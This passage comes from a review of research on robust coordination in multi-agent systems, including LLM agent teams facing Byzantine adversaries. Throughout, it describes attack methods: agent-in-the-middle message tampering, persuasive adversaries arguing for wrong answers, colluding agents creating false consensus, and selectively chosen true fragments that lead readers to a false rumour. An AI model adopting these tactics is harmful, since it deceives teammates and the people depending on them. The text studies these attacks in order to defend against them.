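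Herald's filter checks whether a message fits learned patterns of team behaviour, then compares it with messages from other teammates, giving more weight to teammates already rated as trustworthy. Hu and colleagues report that the filter withstood several types of manipulation. They also note that when most messages are missing, a receiver has few honest ones left for comparison.

### Voting over subsets of messages

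Sun and colleagues defend an agent by having it form every possible subset of a given size from its messages, work out what it would do given each subset, and take a vote among the resulting actions. The agent does not need to judge which messages are false. In training it sees only one random subset at each step, so it learns to act on a few messages at a time.

In a team of nine, an agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are false, the six honest ones form 15 pairs, and the other 13 pairs contain at least one false message. To choose a number, such as a speed, the agent takes the median of 28 suggested values, one from each pair. Because more than half of the values come from honest pairs, the median must lie within the range of those pairs' values, whatever the attacker sends.

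When the agent chooses among separate actions, such as eight headings, the guarantee applies if the winning action gets at least 14 votes, since at least one honest pair must then have supported it. The agent can check the vote count at every step.

For the median, the general condition is that honest subsets outnumber the rest:

C(N − 1 − C, k) > ½ × C(N − 1, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b messages from a, N is the number of agents, k is the size of each subset, and the C inside the brackets is the number of false messages. With three false messages out of eight, only 10 of the 28 pairs are honest, so pairs no longer work, but single messages still do because five of the eight are honest. If half the messages are false, no subset size works, because the dishonest senders can produce as many votes as the honest ones.

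Jamming makes this limit easier to reach. If a jammer blocks four of the six honest messages, the two false ones make up half of what arrives. Sparse networks have the same problem. Drone A hears only B and C, so if one of them sends false messages, half of what A receives is false.

In Sun and colleagues' simulations, the voting agents earned about as much with one or two attackers as with none. With three attackers, voting over pairs of messages carries no guarantee, but the agents still did better than the alternatives. However, Yu and colleagues found that voting greatly reduces performance when nobody attacks, because it suppresses information that only one agent has. Each message appears in only 7 of the 28 pairs, so the other pairs can easily outvote those that contain it.

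Like W-MSR, this method only guarantees a result within the range of honest values, which isn't always safe. The guarantee is useful if honest teammates suggest driving at 40 and 50 miles per hour. But if half of them suggest passing a tree on the left and half on the right, the median may steer the vehicle into the tree.

### Training for broken contact

In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train teams to keep working when their members can no longer coordinate. At the start of each training run, the method splits the team at random into two groups. It hides from each group the observations that reveal most about the other, and sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that have little connection to the larger group's. The method can replace actions more often as the team improves.

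In six StarCraft tasks, this training outperformed earlier methods across a range of attacks. Some of those methods did well against the attacks they had trained on but failed badly when Lee and colleagues broke contact between groups.

The new training, which hid observations from the agents, also prepared teams for missing members. With one of eight units disabled, a team trained this way won 88% of battles. The win rate was 78% when training added random noise to the same observations instead of hiding them, and only 39% when training altered them to mislead the agents.

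These agents see their teammates directly and send no messages, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of false messages. The results are more relevant to network partitions, although the two groups stay apart for the whole run and never have to combine their information.

### Robustness to one problem may not help with another

In a much larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic signals and power grids. Of their 13 disturbances, six affected what agents observed, six affected their actions and one changed the environment, but none altered messages between agents.

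Robustness was measured as the reward a team earned during a disturbance, and resilience as the reward it earned after the disturbance was removed, starting from the state the disturbance had left it in. Teams that cooperated well in normal conditions also tended to cope with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

Robustness didn't reliably carry over from one kind of disturbance to another. Teams that coped with disturbed actions could fail when their observations were disturbed, and teams that coped with a small disturbance to every agent could fail when a larger one affected a single agent. Robustness to any of these disturbances may not extend to false messages.

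Ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task improved normal performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the same three measures. Even so, a new defence that beats an older one by 20% may owe its lead to better settings. Some common choices also did harm. For example, giving all agents one shared network often made teams less robust, especially when the agents had different roles.

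### Selfish agents and the point of collapse

An agent can also harm the team without sending anything false. Aldawsari and Pournaras (2025), in *Optimization under Attack*, simulated agents that each choose one of several plans, such as a schedule for using electricity. Each agent weighs its own discomfort against the cost to the group. Adversaries give their own discomfort more weight, and this weight, from 0 to 1, measures their severity. The agents form a tree, passing combined plans up and feedback down.

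| Task | Agents | Group cost stays low | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 1,000 | Under 30% adversaries, severity below 0.8 | Over 85%, severity at least 0.9 |
| Voting | 266 | Under 50%, severity below 0.9 | Over 70%, severity at least 0.96 |
| Sharing personal data | 72 | Under 20%, severity below 0.2 | Over 50%, severity at least 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the goal |

Aldawsari and Pournaras used an algorithm to sort the costs in each task into low, medium and high bands, and called the high band "collapse". The term is therefore relative to the range of costs in each task. In the voting task, the highest cost was only about twice the lowest, while in the electricity task the cost rose from below 1 to about 4,000.

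The position of adversaries could matter more than their number. In the electricity task, one completely selfish agent at the top of the tree raised the group's cost to 272, while one at the bottom left it at 0.8. At a severity of 0.7 or less, the cost stayed below about 0.5 however many adversaries there were.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for its scale. The abstract reports over 28 billion scenarios, the introduction reports over 13 million experiments, and the totals for the three tasks add up to 193 million. The thresholds come from agents that are selfish but honest, so they don't show how many lying agents such a system could tolerate.

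### What a simulated attack can show

A successful attack in simulation proves that a team has a weakness, at least in that simulation, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the team is robust, because another attacker might succeed. The methods that failed in Lee and colleagues' tests had looked robust against the attacks they were designed to resist. Yu and colleagues tested their filter against four attacks, but not against an attacker that learned over many runs how to defeat it, like the adaptive attacker Sun and colleagues used.

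The voting guarantee is proven for every possible false message, including those nobody has tried, but only while honest messages are in the majority. For a defence without a proof, the most demanding test is an attacker that trains against that defence. The result then covers only the attacks that the attacker learned.

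## Language-model agents: reaching agreement and handling damaged messages

The agents in the proofs and simulations described so far follow a rule or policy built for their task. A language-model agent instead reads its teammates' messages as text, along with written instructions called a prompt, and writes a reply that can differ from run to run. The theorems about W-MSR don't cover such an agent unless something makes it filter and average, so researchers have had to test experimentally whether groups of these agents can agree.

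### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests a very simple version of the problem. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and no agent gains anything from the group choosing one number over another. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposed number and a short written reason, reads what they sent, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or fails after 50 rounds. The group succeeds only if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

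Without adversaries, an ordinary program would finish in two rounds by having every agent announce its starting number and then adopt the lowest one it had seen. The language models had to settle on such a rule themselves, and only 41.6% of 600 runs without adversaries ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%.

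Success rates fell with group size, from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen. In some runs the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. Leaving out this warning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4% and halved the time it took to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four real adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were stalemates that lasted until time ran out, and the groups rarely settled on a wrong number. W-MSR fails in the same way on a graph with too few links, where it still guarantees validity but not liveness.

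The rules of the game probably contributed to the stalemates. With four adversaries among twelve agents, stopping takes eight votes, so if the adversaries vote to continue, a single hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. The honest agents' prompt was also inconsistent. In one place it required all agents to propose the same value, and in another it required only the honest ones to do so. An agent that followed the first version literally would never vote to stop while an adversary disagreed.

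The results with adversaries come from 25 runs per setting, so a success rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The adversaries were also weaker than Byzantine agents because they couldn't block messages or send different messages to different agents, so a stronger attacker might do more than stall the group.

### Filtering the numbers first

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried adding a classical filter. Their groups had 15 honest agents, all running the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and every agent could receive messages from every other agent. The game lasted a fixed number of rounds and succeeded if all honest agents ended on the same number, even if none of them had started with it.

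Under the 3B + 1 rule, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven Byzantine agents if they use a suitable algorithm. The language models often failed with far fewer. In one set of tests, with ten runs per setting, they agreed in seven runs with no Byzantine agents, one run with two and three runs with four. Giving them more rounds didn't reliably help.

Anand and Pappas then had a program remove the highest and lowest numbers from each agent's list before the model was given it. The program removed as many numbers from each end as there were adversaries. The success rate rose to nearly 100% and stayed there even with more than seven adversaries.

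This attack was unusually easy for the filter to handle. The adversaries were not told about the filter. Some were prompted to push towards 50 and others towards 0, so the filter usually removed their numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past it. For instance, if the honest agents were split between 22 and 26, an adversary could keep backing whichever number had less support.

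Part of the filter's benefit came from narrowing the range of numbers each agent saw, rather than from excluding adversaries. In a group with no adversaries, success rose from 60% to 100% when the filter removed six numbers from each end. Each agent then saw only the two or three numbers in the middle, so most of the disagreement was gone before the language model was involved.

On a graph with fewer links, theory guarantees that a suitable update rule tolerates four adversaries. Groups without the filter succeeded in most runs with up to four adversaries on this graph, and filtering added little. The side tests are too small to support fine comparisons. Without the filter, the success rate with two adversaries ranged from 10% to 70% across sets of ten runs at the same randomness setting.

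### Questions with a right answer

When language-model agents work together to answer a question, each can check a teammate's message by working out the answer itself. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that this makes them more sceptical of errors than traditional agents, which simply pass on and count preset answers. In their tests, traditional teams of seven coped with at most two or three malicious members, while language-model teams often still reached the right answer with six.

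These six "malicious" agents were copies of a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and received the same request to solve the problem as the one "honest" agent, GPT-4o-mini. They weren't trying to mislead anyone. On the mathematics questions, between 63% and 71% of the team's answers were right before any discussion. If all six had answered wrongly, the figure could not have exceeded 14%, so more than half of the "malicious" answers must have been correct. The study also used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one didn't. It shows that discussion can help a team with weak members, but it is poor evidence that a team can withstand deliberate deception by six of its seven agents.

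Zheng and colleagues built a method called CP-WBFT on this result. Each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer and adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher confidence. The team then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. One version asks the model how confident it is. Another estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, which requires access to the inside of every agent's model, including the attacker's. In a fully connected team, this second version raised accuracy from 14% to 100% on the ten mathematics questions.

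Self-reported confidence has an obvious weakness, because a liar can always claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, therefore have the receiver judge each message. W-MSR can't be applied directly, since written answers have no highest or lowest value, so their method replaces size with a score:

1. Each agent answers the question and sends its answer to its neighbours.
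2. It uses its own model to score every answer it receives, and its own, from 0 to 1 for correctness.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It writes a new answer using the rest, and the process repeats for six rounds.

The communication graph has to be (F + 1)-robust, which ensures that discarding F answers per agent doesn't cut the team into isolated groups. Lee and colleagues prove that any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee is about scores, so it is only as good as the agent's judgement, and an agent that is confidently wrong may discard the correct answers.

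In the experiments, adversaries sent a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1. The table gives the accuracy of the strong honest agents in fully connected teams of seven:

| Strong model | Questions | Adversaries | Before discussion | After CP-WBFT | After receiver scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 mathematics problems | 1 | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 30 common-sense questions | 1 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
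| GPT-5.6-sol | HMMT-25, a mathematics competition | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Receiver scoring clearly limits the damage, but in these three tests the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. Discussion helped smaller models more. On 500 mathematics problems, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 68% to 72% and its weaker teammates' score from 42% to 55%. Discussion took 91 model calls per question, compared with 7 if each agent had answered alone.

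The attack was again one that the defence was well suited to handle. The method ignores confidence, so false confidence has no effect and only ordinary wrong answers need filtering out. A wrong answer written to persuade the scoring model would be a harder test. The experiments also provide little evidence about sparse networks, because they used a 4-robust graph of seven agents, which by Lee and Panagou's formula needs at least 18 of the 21 possible links.

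### Why the results differ

The four studies measured quite different things:

| Study | Honest agents | Task | False agents | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Agree on any starting number | Try to prevent agreement | Every honest agent holds the same valid number |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama 3.2 3B | Agree on any number | Push towards 0 or 50 | Every honest agent holds the same number |
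| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer a question | Weaker models, mostly answering in good faith | The team's answer is right |
| Lee and colleagues | Various, up to GPT-5.6-sol | Answer a question | Weak answers with false confidence | Honest agents' answers are right |

Agents that can solve a problem tend to agree without coordinating, because each arrives at the same answer. When they choose a number, there is no correct answer to work out, so they have to coordinate. The scoring also adds to the difference in results, because one holdout makes a run fail in the first two studies but only lowers the average or loses the vote in the other two. Good results on questions with a correct answer therefore don't contradict the one-third limit on Byzantine agents, which concerns guaranteed agreement against any possible attack.

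The stalemates, the harm from warnings and the success of filtering numbers all come from experiments on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. None of these studies repeats the number game on a leading model. The effect of group size has some independent support. Berdoz and colleagues note that *AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark of five classic problems including consensus and choosing a leader, also found that coordination got worse in larger networks.

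The closest test on a current model uses a different task. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) examined whether agents with a shared memory would coordinate without being told to. When the replicator rewrote the instructions, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 41 of 50 trials, GPT-5.4 in 2 of 33 valid trials, and GPT-5.4-mini in none of 50. All three did worse than with the original wording. An older model's failure is therefore weak evidence about a new model, and a success may depend on the prompt's wording.

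It is also doubtful how far the classical theorems apply to language-model agents. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested three assumptions of classical consensus theory separately, using 73,080 controlled exchanges with eight models, and all three failed. A robust graph still determines which messages an agent can receive, but it can't ensure that the agent combines them as the proofs require.

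Designers can avoid much of this by letting ordinary code handle the agreement. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), the models only propose and improve answers, while a protocol with a leader runs the rounds and checks whether enough agents agree. This design gives precise conditions for safety and liveness, but it relies on a central coordinator, which a decentralised team is meant to avoid.

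### Readable messages with the wrong contents

All these experiments on agreement assume that every message arrives intact. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They separate the cause of a fault, such as interference or a broken connection, from what the receiving agent observes, and both from the effect on the team's work. A receiver may face a message that is:

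- late
- missing
- readable but changed in meaning
- incomplete or unreadable
- repeated
- out of order or out of date
- in the wrong format

Network faults are hard to identify from their symptoms. In 3,600 runs with faults in the underlying network, a fixed delay sometimes made a message late and sometimes caused a timeout. Lost packets, temporary partitions and reset connections also caused timeouts. In 36% of the runs the agents noticed nothing, often because lower layers of the network had repaired the damage.

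Zhou and colleagues then damaged messages between agents directly, in 100 tasks such as online shopping, website administration and software repair. They used three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Of 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed.

The most worrying failures were silent, meaning that the team carried on as if nothing had happened. These made up 20.7% of failures with complete records. The share was 76.2% when part of the message was missing, 26.3% when its meaning had changed, and zero when the final evidence never arrived. In one run, a message reached the checking agent without three required pieces of evidence, and the agent accepted it because the rest read normally. The final answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence for the answer was incomplete. The failure rates therefore partly reflect strict scoring.

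The arrangement of the agents mattered far more than the model. In a chain, a worker sends its evidence to a checker, which passes it to the agent that decides. In the arrangement the paper calls flat, the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. When there were faults, the flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks and the chains 3.3%. Switching to the flat arrangement made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, while switching to a different model did so for less than 5%.

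The gap between 53.0% and 3.3% depends heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the evidence on its way to the checker, after the direct copy had been sent. When the fault came earlier and both routes depended on the same damaged message, the flat arrangement improved results by less than one percentage point. The basic teams also could not reliably resend lost messages, so a chain that lost its only copy of the evidence was almost certain to fail.

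A team can recover from a lost message if it gets another chance to observe the same thing. In website administration, agents look at pages repeatedly. Of 110 runs with DeepSeek in which one observation went missing, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs that did not receive another table failed.

Lost and damaged messages needed different remedies. Resending messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or repeated, but did little for damaged evidence. The receiver had to check that the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetch it again if it wasn't. This raised success from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete evidence. In one set of 18 runs, this method recovered every chain when only the first delivery was damaged, but none when the replacements had the same fault.

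Checking was useful even when the team succeeded without it. In a separate test, unprotected flat teams completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The second route had corrected the outcome but left the team with a false belief that could affect a later task.

Resending becomes risky when a message triggers an action. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a customer support ticket and never receives the reply. The agent may make the change twice if it tries again, but if it assumes success, the change may never have happened. This is an instance of the two generals' problem. Numbering each request so that the ticket system can recognise a repeat prevents the double update, but the agent still needs a way to look up whether the change was made.

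Timing is also a problem for models that take a while to reason. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* that an update can arrive intact after the receiver has already reasoned from old information. The network records a successful delivery, even though the message came too late to affect the decision. Suppose drone C spends ten seconds planning a route, and D's report that a gully is blocked arrives after three. Unless C checks for new messages before it sets off, it will fly a route planned without that report.

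### Tampering between honest agents

In 2025, He and colleagues described agent-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone alters messages between agents without taking over any of them. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description. On programming tasks, undefended teams built with AutoGen, a common framework, produced the result the attacker wanted every time. Teams built with another framework, CAMEL, were less vulnerable. On multiple-choice questions, the attack made between 1.4% and 89.8% of their answers wrong, depending on how the agents were connected.

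Ordinary web encryption doesn't prevent this when messages pass through a gateway or broker that has to decrypt them. Digital signatures from sender to receiver would, but Lun and colleagues consider it a burden to store and renew secret keys inside agent software that is prone to leaking information. MIRROR uses several routes instead:

1. The sender produces one message and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the message does.
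2. It sends the message and the hash over three routes, and the hash alone over two more.
3. The receiver accepts the message only if at least three of the five routes deliver the same hash and the message matches it.

An attacker can alter both the message and its hash, so only the majority provides protection, as in the 2B + 1 rule for relays. Lun and colleagues do not claim a new algorithm.

The method depends on honest senders and receivers, on every honest route carrying exactly the same bytes, and above all on routes that don't fail together. Five routes through one provider offer no protection if an attacker takes over that provider. If the routes are split two, two and one across three providers, the method can withstand the loss of any one provider. Broken routes also reduce the number of attacked routes the method can tolerate. If an attacker controls one route and two others are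 down, only two matching hashes arrive and the receiver rejects a genuine message.

In the tests, MIRROR blocked every attack on up to two of the five routes and none on three or more. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the design. All the simulated routes ran over one shared system, so the experiments confirm that the software works but don't test whether real routes are independent. MIRROR needed no extra model calls. Asking another language model to judge each message used 35 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, and in some settings blocked up to 44.2% of harmless messages.

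Signatures look like the better choice for the six drones. Only one link connects the two halves of the team, so there are no independent routes to compare, but a signature works over a single link.

### Losing agents, and passing on news by gossip

*Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents drop out permanently. It simulated 25 drones searching for survivors drifting at sea, each controlled by Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than those in the number games. In every round, each drone wrote down what it planned to do, what it knew and what it needed to know. A program called a router compared these notes and sent each plan to a few teammates, such as one that had the missing information or was planning something similar. The teammates accepted the plan, objected or suggested another, and the drone that had proposed it then decided what to do.

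In the harshest test, each drone had an 80% chance of failing during the mission:

| Coordination | Reward kept, compared with no failures | Survivors rescued, out of 100 over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxifield | 73.6% | 60 |
| One record shared by all | 58.3% | 10 |
| Central orchestrator | 38.8% | 10 |
| No communication | 39.8% | 12 |

Much of the difference came from avoiding repeated work. The Proxifield drones covered 52 different cells per 100 searches, while the other teams covered 8 to 14.

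The comparison favours Proxifield because the simulated failures never affected its router, a central component that reads notes from every drone. The orchestrator in the rival team could fail like any other agent. No messages were lost either, so the results don't show how the drones would cope if some could no longer reach the router. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each setting was run only five times.

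Gossip needs no router. Each agent regularly picks a teammate, often at random, and the two exchange what they know. If every informed agent told one new agent per round, news would reach 1,000 agents in ten rounds. Random choices take somewhat longer because agents sometimes pick teammates who already have the news. Large databases have long used gossip to track which machines are working, since news can travel around a failed machine or link. After a partition, the first exchange across the restored link starts to bring the two sides up to date.

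Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, propose running gossip underneath the direct messages that language-model agents already exchange. They acknowledge that gossip spreads false reports as efficiently as true ones, and that outdated reports can keep circulating. The paper is mainly a research agenda, and its experiments use simple simulated processes, so it offers little evidence about how language models would behave.

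Khan and colleagues suggest signing messages and acting on a report only after several independent peers confirm it. It is hard to tell whether confirmations are independent, because gossip protocols are designed to deliver the same report by many paths. Labelling the original observation can prevent double counting, but a language model that rewords a report before passing it on may drop both the label and the signature.

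## Language-model agents: how false claims spread through a group

A genuine member of a group of language-model agents can send the others a false claim in a message that arrives intact and correctly signed. The harm then depends on how far the other members move towards the claim and whether the sender ever changes its position.

### One agent that never moves

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of such influence among people in 1990. Each agent i holds an opinion b_i, such as its probability that cell 40 is clear. In every round it mixes its initial opinion, its current one and those of its neighbours:

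b_i(t+1) = γ s_i + (1 − γ) [α b_i(t) + (1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

s_i is agent i's initial opinion, and γ is the agent's stubbornness, the weight it keeps on that opinion. α is the weight on its current opinion relative to its neighbours' opinions, and w_ij is the share of its attention it gives to neighbour j, where the shares add up to 1. When γ = 0, the rule is ordinary averaging.

Suppose all six drones can hear one another. Five honest drones start at 0, sure that cell 40 is occupied, and D insists on 1. Each honest drone gives equal weight to its five teammates, and α is 0.5. If γ is 0, the honest drones close a tenth of their remaining gap to D each round. They reach 0.65 after ten rounds and eventually agree with D completely.

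If γ is 0.2, the honest drones keep giving some weight to their initial opinions. They move to 0.08 in the first round and 0.14 in the second, and settle at about 0.29. The drawback is that honest drones with different initial opinions would no longer fully agree with one another.

D's position also matters. If D is the hub of a star, the others hear only D and settle at 0.67. If D is one of five outer drones around an honest hub, the hub settles at 0.21 and the other outer drones at 0.14.

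A larger team dilutes D's influence only if each member gives D less weight. In a fully connected team with 100 honest drones that weight everyone equally, the honest drones settle at 0.02. If D still gets a fifth of each honest drone's total weight, they settle at 0.29 again, however many there are.

### Fitting the model to real conversations

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested whether groups of language models behave like this. They used six models in groups of four, six or eight, where one member always defended a wrong answer. The groups discussed 200 multiple-choice questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool. Each agent first answered alone, then took part in ten rounds of discussion, giving a probability for every option in each round. Abedini and colleagues later fitted the equation, which the agents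 never saw, to these probabilities.

The equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in opinions, depending on the language model and the task. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. A forecast of no change might also have done well on this second test, because opinions usually settled within ten rounds. The prompts had also given agents levels of agreeableness and persuasiveness inspired by the equation, which may have helped the fit.

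Abedini and colleagues measured the damage on questions that every honest agent got right when nobody attacked. They counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% with the attacker on the edge of a star. The three cases rank in the same order in the worked example. Enlarging the group from four to eight agents generally reduced the damage, but helped least against an attacker at the hub. A team that routes everything through one coordinating agent is therefore at considerable risk if that agent is compromised.

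A stubborn neighbour can influence other agents without being malicious. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* (2026), three models discussed photographs of plants, with no attacker. Grok-4.20-Fast changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict.

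### False information without a liar

An honest agent can also bring in a false claim it has read. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some agents a short false passage along with the question. They did not warn these agents that the passage might be wrong or tell them to mislead anyone. The 1,142 questions covered facts, everyday ethics and common-sense reading, and the agents ran on Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7 or GPT-OSS.

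A single agent lost between 12 and 55 percentage points of accuracy after reading a false passage. The loss depended on the model, the type of question and which model had written the passage. Groups of three that debated the question did much better if only one member had read the passage. The first version of the paper, from June, attributed this to the debate.

The revised version adds a fairer comparison, in which three agents, one of which has read the false passage, answer separately and then vote. Debate did no better than this vote. The two agents that had not read the passage protected the group by outnumbering the third, but they rarely changed its answer. In debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for separate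 answers.

Discussion helped a little when all three agents had read the passage. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question type, the passage lowered scores less in a debate than in a vote among separate answers. It still lowered the debating groups' scores by 14 to 47 points, to well below the score of a single agent that had never read it.

The best way to reach a decision depended on how many agents were misinformed. Under the rule that Becker and colleagues call consensus, the last speaker decides after reading the discussion. With one misinformed agent in three, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on the ethics questions and, for one model, on the reading questions, mainly because the misinformed agent sometimes spoke last. With all three misinformed, consensus did about as well as voting or up to 9 points better. The pattern isn't firm, since consensus usually matched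 or beat voting in the five-agent debates, partly because the software couldn't read some of GLM-4.7's votes.

These losses come from unusually effective passages. The debates used only the minority of passages that two language-model judges approved. On questions with two possible answers, the rejected passages did between a seventh and a third as much damage.

### An adversary that argues

False claims do more harm when the agent making them is trying to persuade the others. In *When collaboration fails* by Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), a single adversary making confident, coherent but misleading arguments lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding more agents or more rounds of debate did not reliably help. Letting agents look up documents could strengthen the attack, because it made flawed arguments seem more credible.

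This doesn't contradict the finding that uninformed majorities protect a group. The misinformed agents in Becker and colleagues' debates were fairly stubborn but no more persuasive than the others. Their answers spread because they disagreed more often and sometimes had the last word. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, such an agent has a high γ but only an ordinary share of attention, so adding members dilutes its influence. A skilled persuader may keep a large share of everyone's attention however many members join, like D in the team of 100. Kraidia and colleagues did not describe their results in these terms, but the model offers a plausible reason why a larger group might not help.

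Other experiments support the idea that presentation matters. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studied an agent that decides after hearing from its peers. The agent's accuracy fell as the opposing group grew, as the peers became more capable and as their arguments got longer.

Group size did help in *When Allies Turn Foes* by Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), where adversaries gave false answers to questions on general knowledge, medicine and common sense. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy groups running GPT-4.1-mini lost between the first and third rounds:

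| Honest agents | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 78 |
| 2 | 32 | 47 |
| 3 | 13 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 22 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 |

Most of the benefit came from reducing the adversaries' share of the group. With one adversary for every two honest agents, a group of three lost 32 points and a group of six lost 22. With equal numbers of adversaries and honest agents, doubling the group from two to four reduced the loss only from 52 to 47. For groups running another model, QwQ-32B, doubling the size at the same proportions increased the loss. The study used 100 of these questions and at most five honest agents, so small differences mean little and the results may not extend to large teams.

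Adversaries also did less damage when they joined after a group had reached agreement. This resistance is useful if the group agreed on the right answer, but it could also make a wrong answer harder to correct.

*GroupGuard* (2026) describes how malicious agents can also work together, backing one another's claims to create a false consensus. An honest agent may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, which is the same error that causes double counting.

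### True reports that support a false conclusion

An agent can mislead its teammates without sending anything false. Suppose D looks at cell 40 ten times with a poor camera. Six looks suggest that the cell is clear and four that it is occupied, and each look favours its answer by 3 to 2. Together, the ten looks favour "clear" by 2.25 to 1. If D reports only the four looks that suggest somebody is there, A calculates odds of about 5 to 1 that the cell is occupied.

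A could check each of the four reports and find them all accurate. A signature wouldn't help either, since D did make those observations. A's mistake is to assume that D would have reported the other six observations too. If D had to number its observations, A would at least notice the gaps, though lost messages leave the same gaps.

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a similar problem using posts about six real news events. A group of attackers chose and arranged true fragments so that together they suggested a rumour. Other agents, acting as neutral analysts, read the fragments among ordinary posts and drew their own conclusions. On average, they accepted the rumour in 74.4% of attempts for eight proprietary models and 70.6% for six open ones.

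A fact-checker that examined one post at a time would have approved every post, because none contained the false conclusion. The analysts reached it themselves by assuming that unrelated events were connected. They then defended it with their own reasons, so an agent further along would receive what looked like an independent analysis.

The averages cover unverified rumours as well as ones known to be false, and they include any cases where a model would have believed the rumour after seeing an ordinary selection of posts. The 14 models were all versions of GPT, Claude or Qwen, mostly small or fairly old. Results ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest Claude model tested.

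The evidence is mixed for Hu and colleagues' conclusion that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead. The reasoning versions of two Qwen models were 12 and 5 points more vulnerable than the ordinary versions, and asking models to reason step by step added another 3 to 5 points. But among the GPT-4.1 models, the largest was misled least often.

Hu and colleagues tried leaving the final decision to a majority vote among several analysts, and to a more capable judge that could read both the analyses and the raw posts. Both still accepted the rumour well over half the time. The analysts had all read the same selected evidence, so their votes were not independent.

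### False claims in stored conversations

A false claim can outlast the agent that made it. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, an early study of small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters). Five agents chatted about a fact, and an attacker had planted a false version of it in one of them. The honest agents increasingly adopted the false version as the conversation went on.

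Invented evidence made some models much more likely to repeat a false claim. In a separate test with single agents, Vicuna 7B gave a particular false answer 1.5% of the time without prompting, 47.7% of the time after reading a bare assertion of it, and 87.1% of the time when the assertion came with invented evidence. Gemma 7B repeated the bare assertion 96% of the time, which left little room for evidence to increase the rate.

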